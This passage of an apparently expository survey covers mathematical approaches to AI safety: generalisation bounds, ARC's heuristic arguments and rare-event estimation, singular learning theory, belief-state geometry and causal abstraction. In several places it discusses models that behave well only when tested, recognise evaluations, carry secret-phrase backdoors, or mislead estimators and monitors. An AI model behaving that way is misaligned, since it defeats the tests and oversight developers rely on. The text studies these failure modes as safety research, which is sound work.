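Useful bounds therefore require heavy compression. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023) compressed language models by training them in a form with few adjustable numbers. They obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for pretrained language models, with up to nearly a billion parameters. Larger models were more compressible and had better bounds.

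But models compressed this much wrote poor text, and the method gave no useful bounds for models with several billion parameters. It also counted each document as one example, although a document contains many tokens. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, counted tokens instead. The tokens in a document depend on one another, so they used martingales to compare each token's error with the error expected given the text before it. With far more examples, they could compress the models less and obtain non-vacuous bounds for models up to LLaMA2-70B, which people use in practice.

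That model has about 500 times as many parameters as VGG-16, the largest network in the verification competition, but the property is much weaker. The bound limits the compressed model's average error in predicting the next token of text like its training data. One answer in a million that helps somebody build a weapon would hardly change that average. A fresh test is often more informative about the average than the bound is. With 10,000 independent new examples, the true error is at most about 1.2 percentage points above the measured one, with 95% confidence, however large the model. Generalisation bounds are useful mainly because they help explain why such large models learn patterns and don't just memorise their training data.

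### Unrelated until shown otherwise

The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of AI safety, wants to estimate failure rates that are too small to measure by sampling. It supported the work on compact proofs, but concluded that provable guarantees for large networks are unworkable in the long run. Its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) attributes this to the worst-case error terms that weakened the compact proofs. To avoid them, a proof would have to show that a network's small interactions follow no harmful pattern, and the absence of a pattern is very hard to prove. For example, about a tenth of the first million digits of π are zeros, which is easy to check by counting, but it is very hard to prove that this continues forever.

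Christiano, Neyman and Xu (2022), in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, propose heuristic arguments instead. A heuristic argument derives an estimate from the structure of a problem, as a proof does, but assumes that things are unrelated until somebody points out a relation. If A and B have known probabilities and nobody knows how they are connected, the default estimate is

P(A and B) ≈ P(A) × P(B).

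One of their examples is twin primes, which are pairs of primes that differ by 2. There are 78,498 primes below a million, so a random number in that range is prime with probability 0.0785. If "x is prime" and "x + 2 is prime" were unrelated, there would be 1,000,000 × 0.0785² ≈ 6,160 pairs.

The estimate doubles to 12,320 once we account for the fact that every prime except 2 is odd, and that if x is odd, so is x + 2. Multiples of 3 require another correction. The fraction of x for which neither x nor x + 2 is a multiple of 3 is 1/3, whereas it would be (2/3)² = 4/9 if the two were independent. Multiplying the estimate by 3/4 corrects for this and brings it to 9,240. Similar corrections for 5, 7, 11 and so on bring it to about 8,140, compared with the true number of 8,169.

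A missed relation can also ruin an estimate. For primes that differ by 1, the starting estimate is again 6,160, but the only such pair is 2 and 3, because one of any two neighbouring numbers is even. Christiano and colleagues give a subtler case from Fermat's Last Theorem. Their basic argument gives a probability of 100% that a³ + b³ = c³ has a solution in positive whole numbers, but it has none. The equation has a structure that produces large solutions from smaller ones, so without small solutions there can't be any large ones. The basic argument accounted for chance, but not for the possibility that somebody would find such a structure.

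### Counting the surprise

If a network's behaviour can have many explanations, researchers need a way to compare them. The Center's method, surprise accounting, measures how much luck an explanation leaves unexplained. An event with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so a coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. The score is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation,

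and lower is better.

The Alignment Research Center demonstrates this on a small logical circuit with eight inputs. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. With no explanation, each output is like a coin toss, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an OR, which outputs TRUE for three quarters of random inputs. Specifying that it is an OR rather than an AND takes 1 bit and reduces the remaining surprise to 256 × log₂(4/3), or about 106 bits. The explanation and the remaining surprise then total about 107 bits.

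A better explanation is that the bottom half of the circuit is the opposite of the top half. Wherever one has an AND, the other has an OR, and the NOT gates match this pattern. Describing the pattern and the final OR takes 23 bits. No surprise remains, because "A or not A" is always true, so the total is 23 bits. This explanation is a proof, but surprise accounting can also score explanations that are not proofs.

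Under this method, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total score. This is reasonable, but the score depends on what one considers surprising. The OR gate adds 1 bit only if ORs and ANDs were equally likely, and there is no agreement on which possibilities are equally likely in a trained network.

### Outputs that almost never happen

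Wu and Hilton tested several ways of estimating the probability of rare outputs in three small transformers with one, two and four layers. They fed each model random text of eight kinds, such as English words or fragments of Python code, and estimated how often it would choose a particular next token. To measure the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of text. They then selected up to 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could use roughly 65,000 runs, so with ordinary sampling the token would almost always have failed to appear, giving an estimate of zero.

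Two of the methods use importance sampling, which makes the rare event common in the test and then corrects for its higher frequency. Suppose a model fails only when its input contains a word that appears in one input in a million. A tester can put the word into half of the inputs, see many failures, and count each as two millionths of a failure. In general, if p(x) is the normal probability of input x and q(x) its probability in the test, each failure counts as p(x)/q(x). One method changes the probability of each input token separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk that favours inputs likely to produce the target.

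The remaining two methods look at activations, the numbers inside the model, and can work without finding any input that produces the target. The simpler one fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's score and the highest score. The other splits the model's final internal state into two parts, a and b, and assumes they are independent. Any a can then be combined with any b, even from a different run, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

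Wu and Hilton scored an estimate q of a true probability p by p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A perfect estimate scores 0. An estimate scores 1.5 if it is about a quarter of p or 11 times p.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to ordinary sampling here) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Splitting the internal state | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
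| Importance sampling, separate tokens | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best at every size. Splitting the internal state beat plain sampling, but its advantage shrank in the larger models. More runs helped it only up to a point, which suggests that a and b were not really independent. The scores make all the methods look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to other tokens whose true probabilities they knew. Nobody would have true probabilities to fit such a curve to for a catastrophe that has never happened.

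The Center still prefers methods that use activations, because importance sampling works only if testers can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled 256-bit summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen hash, but anyone can estimate the probability of that hash as 2⁻²⁵⁶ by treating the output as random. If a model misbehaved only for one such hash, no search would find an input that causes the failure.

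Later researchers have combined the two ideas. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) searches for rare events among the activations of trained transformers. It also describes a method that steers a model's activations to make unsafe answers common, then reweights the answers to estimate how often the original model gives them.

### Cheaper than sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center set itself the goal of estimating a network's average output at least as accurately as sampling does with the same amount of computation. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example of how understanding a network could improve on sampling. Suppose a detector reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with probability one in a million. If researchers know that the conditions are independent, they can estimate each probability with about a million samples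 and multiply the three to get 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating the catastrophe's probability directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples.

The Center conjectures that this is possible in general. For any type of network, there should be an estimator that matches the accuracy of sampling in about the same computing time when given a short explanation of the particular network's structure. The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning it never assumes that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose an estimator guesses by default that a network outputs 0 on average, then checks 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimator corrects its guess only for those 100 inputs, so with 2ⁿ possible inputs its estimate is 100/2ⁿ. This correction seems too small when the tested inputs are representative, but a model that behaves well only when tested could not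 mislead the estimator by behaving well on the tests.

*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) reports the Center's clearest success. MLPs (multilayer perceptrons) are plain networks in which every unit feeds every unit of the next layer. The researchers estimated the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running any inputs through the networks.

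For example, if a single unit's input z follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average of ReLU(z) is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this from 10,000 samples would typically give an error of about 0.006. A unit in the next layer adds up many such outputs, and in a wide network the sum again roughly follows a bell curve, so the calculation can continue layer by layer. The method also tracks cumulants, which measure how groups of units vary together, to correct for the difference from a true bell curve. Tracking larger groups makes the estimate more accurate but takes more computation.

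Wu and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of layers and a strict enough accuracy target, the method needs less computation than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof assumes that each unit applies a polynomial, but the experiments used ReLU. With 256 units per layer, the method beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight hidden layers, the most elaborate version did worse than sampling. The comparison counts arithmetic operations, but the current software spends most of its running time on steps that add little to that count.

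The method did especially well on rare events. The researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as 5,695 runs of the network. With that much computation, sampling is worse than guessing zero for events rarer than one in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that. These results are strong evidence that sampling is not always the best way to learn about a network, though a random network has learned nothing and has no behaviour anyone would want to guarantee.

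### Objections and the Center's replies

There is no agreed standard for a good heuristic argument, and "mechanistic" has no formal definition. Christiano and colleagues list properties that a good estimator should have, such as never contradicting a proof, but know of no estimator that has them all. Their own method can give a negative estimate for the average of a square. For example, let X, Y and Z each have mean 0 and variance 1, and let Y have covariance 0.9 with both X and Z. If the method treats X and Z as uncorrelated, it estimates the average of (X − 2Y + Z)² as 6 − 3.6 − 3.6 = −1.2.

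The Center replies that it can now judge a method by whether it beats sampling, which anyone can test. This is an improvement on comparing intuitions, but the test works only where someone can find the true answer. Wu and Hilton needed billions of runs to find it for probabilities near one in a billion, and nobody could find it for a probability of 10⁻¹⁸.

People or AI systems could also game the estimate. Suppose 1,000 coin tosses each count +1 for heads and −1 for tails, so the total is probably near zero. Someone who reveals only the heads can push the estimate to about 500 without saying anything false. Christiano and colleagues show that letting an opponent answer doesn't always fix this. This vulnerability is a serious disadvantage compared with machine-checked proofs, which people can accept even from an untrusted AI.

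Christiano and colleagues reply that the worst cases seem to involve only badly behaved quantities, and that the estimates are still reasonable when nobody has chosen the arguments to mislead. In the Center's current plan, a separate algorithm would build the explanation by monitoring the network during training. The estimator would not check that explanation, so the algorithm that built it would become part of the trusted base.

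The Center also hopes to train models to lower their estimated probability of catastrophe, but such training might produce a model whose danger the estimator misses. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what running it would reveal, and a dangerous network might be scrambled in the same way. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), the Center's researcher Mike Winer responds that one must therefore watch the training, when the structure first appears, as well as inspecting the finished network.

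The most serious doubt is whether any of this will scale to large trained models. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* identifies finding the explanations as the likely main technical risk. The Center argues that since training finds the structure, an algorithm running alongside it should be able to record that structure with about the same amount of compute. Doubling the compute used for training would be worthwhile to avoid a catastrophe. But training finds structure that improves the model's performance, and an explanation of a rare failure may not improve anything measured during training.

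Real prompts are also difficult because, unlike the random inputs, they don't follow a known formula. Winer would learn about them by ordinary sampling, arguing that training may have optimised the model to fool the developers, but nobody has optimised the outside world to do so. This argument is less convincing when attackers write some of the prompts.

So far the evidence comes from simple cases. The Alignment Research Center reported substantial progress, but not a full solution, on networks with one very wide hidden layer where training sets only the last layer of weights. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* offers at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates of random networks, which have 32 layers according to the contestant jamesrahenry. The Center's *AlgZoo* collects trained models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lack a full explanation. Winer writes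 that the Center does not fully understand a single non-trivial case of turning a network's structure into a better estimate, and that continued failure on simple models would be "a huge red flag".

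## Do mathematical theories of learning match what is measured inside models?

The Alignment Research Center's estimates depend on knowing how a network is organised inside, and researchers know this for very few networks. Experiments can test claims about this organisation from three mathematical theories. Singular learning theory concerns which solutions training settles on. Computational mechanics concerns what a network must store to predict well, and causal abstraction defines when an algorithm correctly describes a network.

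### How much room a solution has

Many settings of a network's parameters compute the same function. If a network outputs (u + v)x, raising u and lowering v by the same amount changes nothing. Statisticians call such models singular, and much of classical statistics excludes them. Sumio Watanabe developed singular learning theory to cover them. Its central formula compares regions of parameter space:

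F ≈ nL + λ log n.

Here n is the number of training examples, L is the lowest average loss (error per example) in the region, log is the natural logarithm, and F is the region's free energy. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all parameter settings instead of choosing one. It gives each region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so regions with lower F are more probable.

The remaining symbol, λ, is the local learning coefficient. It describes how fast the volume of good settings shrinks as one demands a lower loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, ignoring a possible logarithmic factor,

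V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

For the loss w₁² + w₂², the parameter settings with loss below ε form a disc of area πε, so λ = 1. For the loss (u + v)², they form a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ = ½. When the data determine all d parameters, λ is d/2, and each direction in parameter space that doesn't affect the loss lowers it. A small λ therefore means a simple solution whose parameters don't need to be precise.

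The formula trades accuracy against simplicity. Suppose one solution has a loss of 0.50 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.49 and λ = 50. The second has an advantage of 0.01n from its lower loss but a penalty of 40 log n for its greater complexity. With 10,000 examples, the advantage is 100 and the penalty is 368, so the learner prefers the simpler solution. Beyond about 43,000 examples, it prefers the more accurate one. The theory therefore predicts that a Bayesian learner can jump from one solution to another as the data accumulate. Ordinary training follows a single path through parameter space, so the prediction applies to it only by analogy.

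Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large language model. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, estimate it with a random walk that starts from the trained parameters. Each step moves towards lower loss, adds some noise and pulls the walk back towards its starting point. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start),

where β controls how strongly the walk favours low loss. If the solution has a lot of room, the walk rarely leaves the low-loss region and the estimate is small. The estimates were accurate for deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters. Such networks only multiply matrices, and mathematicians have worked out their λ exactly. For ordinary networks there is no known value to compare with.

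### Stages of training

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimate while training a language model with three million parameters. They used plateaus in the curve to divide training into five stages, then looked for matching changes in the model. In the first stage, the model learned which token tends to follow which, and in the second it learned common phrases. During the third and fourth, it formed an induction circuit, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that whatever followed it then will follow again. They found no significant change in the fifth.

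A second model, with 50,000 parameters, had to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. In its third and fourth stages it kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones, and λ fell. Someone watching only the average loss would have missed this. It is a good example of what measuring λ could offer, but it comes from one tiny model. Hoogland and colleagues also had to apply λ throughout training, although the theory defines it only at a minimum of the loss. The standard account of jumps predicts that λ rises, and no theory yet explains the stages in which it falls.

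*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) tested a different prediction in larger models, that parameters need more precision when λ is larger. The researchers rounded the parameters of Pythia models, a family of open language models, to increasingly coarse grids until the loss rose by 0.5. For models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, the number of grid values needed rose linearly with the estimated λ over much of training, and the linear fit explained 98% of the variation (R² = 0.98). But both quantities also rise during training, so a shared trend could account for some of the agreement.

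The estimates themselves are doubtful. They were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, which Urdshals and colleagues list as unrealistic. They set nβ to 30, so an estimate of 100 means that the loss rose by 3.3 on average during the walk. An increase that large typically makes the probability given to the correct next token 28 times lower. The formula describes the area immediately around a solution, and a walk that raises the loss this much has probably left that area.

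Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, found the same problem in Pythia-1B. The usual random walk moved each parameter by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions. They confined their own measurements to the region where predictions stay nearly the same.

They then compared the results with a circuit for closing nested brackets, as in ( [ ] ), which they had found separately by switching off parts of the model and watching its predictions. The circuit consisted of 26 of the model's 144 components. At the end of training, the components with a high estimated λ tended to be those whose removal mattered most, with a rank correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where they had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16.

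Ji and colleagues also followed a simpler measure, the curvature of the loss, through 154 checkpoints. Changes in curvature had a correlation of 0.51 with changes in a component's importance. The correlation was nearly the same, 0.50, when each component's curvature was compared with the typical importance across the whole model. Curvature therefore indicates that something in the model is changing but is a poor guide to which component.

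### Which examples shape which parts

Researchers can use the same random walk to predict the effect of changing the training data. Let φ be anything measurable about the network, ℓ its loss on one training example and L its average loss. The susceptibility of φ to that example is

χ = −Cov(φ, ℓ − L),

where Cov is the covariance during the walk. If φ tends to be high when the loss on the example is unusually low, χ is positive, and giving the example more weight in training should raise φ. Nobody has to retrain the network to calculate this.

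*Structural Inference* (2025) introduced the method and used it to separate known groups of attention heads in a model with three million parameters. *Towards Spectroscopy* (Gordon, Baker and colleagues, 2026) calculated susceptibilities for 780,000 tokens in context in Pythia-14M and found 510 clusters of tokens with similar values, such as the exponent 2 in formulas or opening brackets after function names. Half of the clusters matched features that a different interpretability method had found in Pythia-70M, and the clusters stayed coherent in models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. This agreement is evidence that the clusters are real, but it does little to test the free energy formula.

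Reversing the calculation gives a way to steer training. Researchers choose a desired change in φ and work out how to reweight the training examples to produce it. *Patterning* (2026) used this to speed up or delay the formation of the induction circuit in a small language model. The method assumes that ordinary training finds the solutions a Bayesian learner would favour.

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, applied it to a nine-billion-parameter reward model. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. After the researchers reweighted the training data and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on questions where the wrong answer had the fancier style, but fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on questions where the right answer did. Overall accuracy therefore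 hardly changed. The model also got worse at recognising good answers to safety questions that a chatbot should answer. The researchers traced this decline to a small class of training pairs and confirmed the cause with a further experiment.

This is the most convincing practical result of the three theories, because the researchers intervened and the model changed in the direction they had calculated. But they used the same benchmark to set their target and to measure their success. On a separate benchmark, accuracy fell by 1.4 percentage points.

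### Beliefs in a triangle

Computational mechanics asks what an observer must remember about the past to predict the future as well as possible. Suppose a process produces a 0, then a 1, then a random digit, and repeats. It has three hidden states, depending on which of these comes next. An observer who starts at an unknown point gives each state a probability of one third. These three probabilities are the observer's belief, η. After seeing a token x, the observer updates it to

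η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾),

where the table T⁽ˣ⁾ gives the probability of producing x while moving from each state to each other state.

A first token of 1 is either the fixed 1, which had a prior probability of 1/3, or a random digit that happened to be 1, which had a prior probability of 1/6. The random digit therefore comes next with probability 2/3, and the fixed 0 with probability 1/3. If the second token is 0, the fixed 0 and the fixed 1 are equally likely to follow. An observer who saw 0 and then 1 would know that the random digit comes next. This observer and the one who saw 1 and then 0 both give the next token an even chance of being 0 or 1, but they expect different tokens after that, so a good predictor must distinguish the two beliefs.

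A belief about three states can be drawn as a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that a transformer trained on such sequences would store these points in the same arrangement in its activations. Their main test used another three-state process, called Mess3, which produces the letters A, B and C. Its possible beliefs form a fractal in the triangle.

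They trained a small transformer on these letters and recorded the 64 numbers in its final layer for every possible input. If a stands for these numbers and b for the correct belief, they used linear regression to find the best W and c in

b ≈ Wa + c.

The fitted points reproduced the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when the researchers fitted W and c on 20% of the inputs and tested them on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the points collapsed to the middle of the triangle, so the fractal was not just an artifact of the regression.

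They also tested a process in which different beliefs often imply the same next token. Distances between the stored points matched distances between beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between next-token predictions (R² of 0.31). The network was therefore storing information about tokens beyond the next one.

These were precise predictions that could easily have failed. But the processes had only three to five hidden states, and Shai and colleagues did not test whether the network uses the stored beliefs or how it updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) gives a theory of how attention's updates depart from the ideal rule.

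### From invented processes to real text

Real text depends on too many hidden states for a network to track every combination. For five independent processes of three states each, a joint belief over all 3⁵ = 243 combinations takes 242 numbers, while five separate beliefs take ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, trained small transformers on five processes of this size and found that the activations used about ten dimensions. When the processes were not independent, the networks still learned separate beliefs first, even though this made their predictions worse, and added dimensions later.

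*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used data closer to real language. While a language model wrote ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations in one of eight directions arranged in a ring, occasionally switching to a neighbouring direction. Jerpelea then trained a 110-million-parameter transformer on the text alone. Linear regression on this transformer's activations predicted an ideal observer's beliefs about the current direction with an R² of 0.49.

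But a second transformer reached 0.41 on the same text, although it was trained on text in which the direction jumped at random instead of following the ring. Most of the score therefore reflects recognising the current direction, which doesn't require knowing how the directions follow one another. Jerpelea has better evidence that the first transformer learned the ring. Its average activations for the eight directions fitted a ring in the true order better than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. The true order was not the best fit for the second transformer's activations.

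Nobody knows the hidden states in a real language model, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features that form a triangle or its equivalent in more dimensions. The search found 13 candidates. In five of them, the position in the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. None of three random comparison groups passed this test. Pushing the activations towards a corner changed the model's text roughly as expected in only one of the five, a group that seems to concern whether a text is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary, which is fair, since pushing the random groups had some effect too.

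### Swapping activations

Causal abstraction doesn't predict what networks will learn. It states what somebody claims when they say that a network runs a certain algorithm. The claim needs a mapping from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. The algorithm correctly describes the network if, for every allowed change to those activations,

changing the network and then applying the mapping gives the same result as applying the mapping and then changing the algorithm.

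This closely resembles the refinement proof for seL4. The seL4 team proved the match for all states, whereas interpretability researchers usually test it on samples.

Suppose a network adds three numbers, a, b and c, and a researcher proposes that it first computes s = a + b and then adds c. In the mapping, certain activations hold s. To test this, the researcher runs the network on 1, 2, 3, where s is 3, and on 4, 5, 9, where s is 9. The researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations for s with those from the second. If the proposal is right, the network should now output 9 + 3 = 12. If it still outputs 6, those activations do not hold an s that the network uses. Repeating this with many pairs of inputs gives a success rate.

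In their study of brackets in Pythia-1B, Ji and colleagues used a related test. They identified the part of the activations that seemed to record which brackets were still open. Removing it reduced accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random parts of the same size left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model does use this information. But when they kept only the parts that their proposed algorithm accounts for, the model retained about 76% of its preference for the right bracket over a wrong one. The algorithm is a good partial description, and a proof about it would leave the remaining 24% unexplained.

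### When the mapping does the work

These tests depend on which mappings one allows. Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an arbitrarily powerful mapping can match any neural network to any algorithm. A successful fit with such a mapping is therefore no evidence of which algorithm the network uses. The adding network gives some idea of why. Suppose it computes b + c first, but its activations still contain enough information to work out a and b. A powerful mapping can extract a and b and add them itself, producing an s that the network never computed.

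The usual defence is to allow only linear mappings, as most interpretability researchers already do, because a linear mapping is too simple to perform much of the computation itself. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* argues that this relies on an assumption about how networks store information. The work on belief states gives the assumption some support, since linear regression recovered the predicted shapes. But Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that handles one of their processes perfectly without storing the beliefs linearly. A researcher who allowed only linear mappings could therefore miss something that a network computes.

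Another possible reply is to penalise complicated mappings, for example by counting the bits needed to describe them, as surprise accounting does for explanations. This would rule out the worst cases, but researchers have not agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler mapping. They can also try the same kind of mapping on an untrained network. If it fits equally well there, the fit is not evidence about what training produced.

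The objection matters less for proofs that a network's outputs stay within limits, because any mapping that makes the proof work will do, just as a software proof can use any invariant that works. It is much more serious for claims about what a network is doing internally, such as "this model is not planning to deceive its users", because with a flexible enough mapping, somebody could find an honest algorithm in a deceptive model.

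### Premises, warnings and bounds

A safety argument could use a measurement from one of these theories as a premise. For example, if developers could reliably read from a model's activations whether it treats its current situation as a test, they could discard the tests it had recognised. In Jerpelea's experiment, however, the regression identified the true state as the most likely one only 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the ideal observer. A good average fit also doesn't limit the error for a particular input, and a model might store its beliefs differently in situations unlike those used for the regression.

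Changes in λ could serve as a warning sign that developers should examine a model more closely. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to agents that learn from rewards, and suggests that estimates for single layers might reveal internal changes before they show in behaviour. A constant bias in the estimates matters less here, because a warning sign doesn't need an exact value. But λ would miss rare dangers. Suppose a model misbehaves only when its input contains a secret phrase, which appears in one training text in a million. Even if the random walk destroyed this behaviour and the loss on those texts rose by 10, the average loss would rise by only 0.00001. With nβ = 30, this would add 0.0003 to an estimate in the hundreds.

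The theory of λ also comes close to giving a generalisation bound. For a Bayesian learner trained on a large number n of examples, the expected extra loss on new examples is about λ/n. As with generalisation bounds, this is an average loss on data like the training data. But nobody can use the formula as a guarantee for a deployed language model. It holds only as n approaches infinity, so it doesn't bound the loss for any particular n. It also describes a Bayesian learner, while developers train models by gradient descent. Finally, researchers estimate λ with a random walk, and nobody can bound the error of that estimate for a large transformer.

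Causal abstraction is a more direct way to get a bound, because a proof about a simple algorithm also applies to a network wherever the two give the same output. Random tests can bound how often the two disagree, but testers who can recognise a bad output could get an equally good bound by checking the network's outputs directly. Getting a stronger guarantee from the algorithm would require proving that it agrees with the network on every input in some region, as Hadad and colleagues did for small image classifiers.
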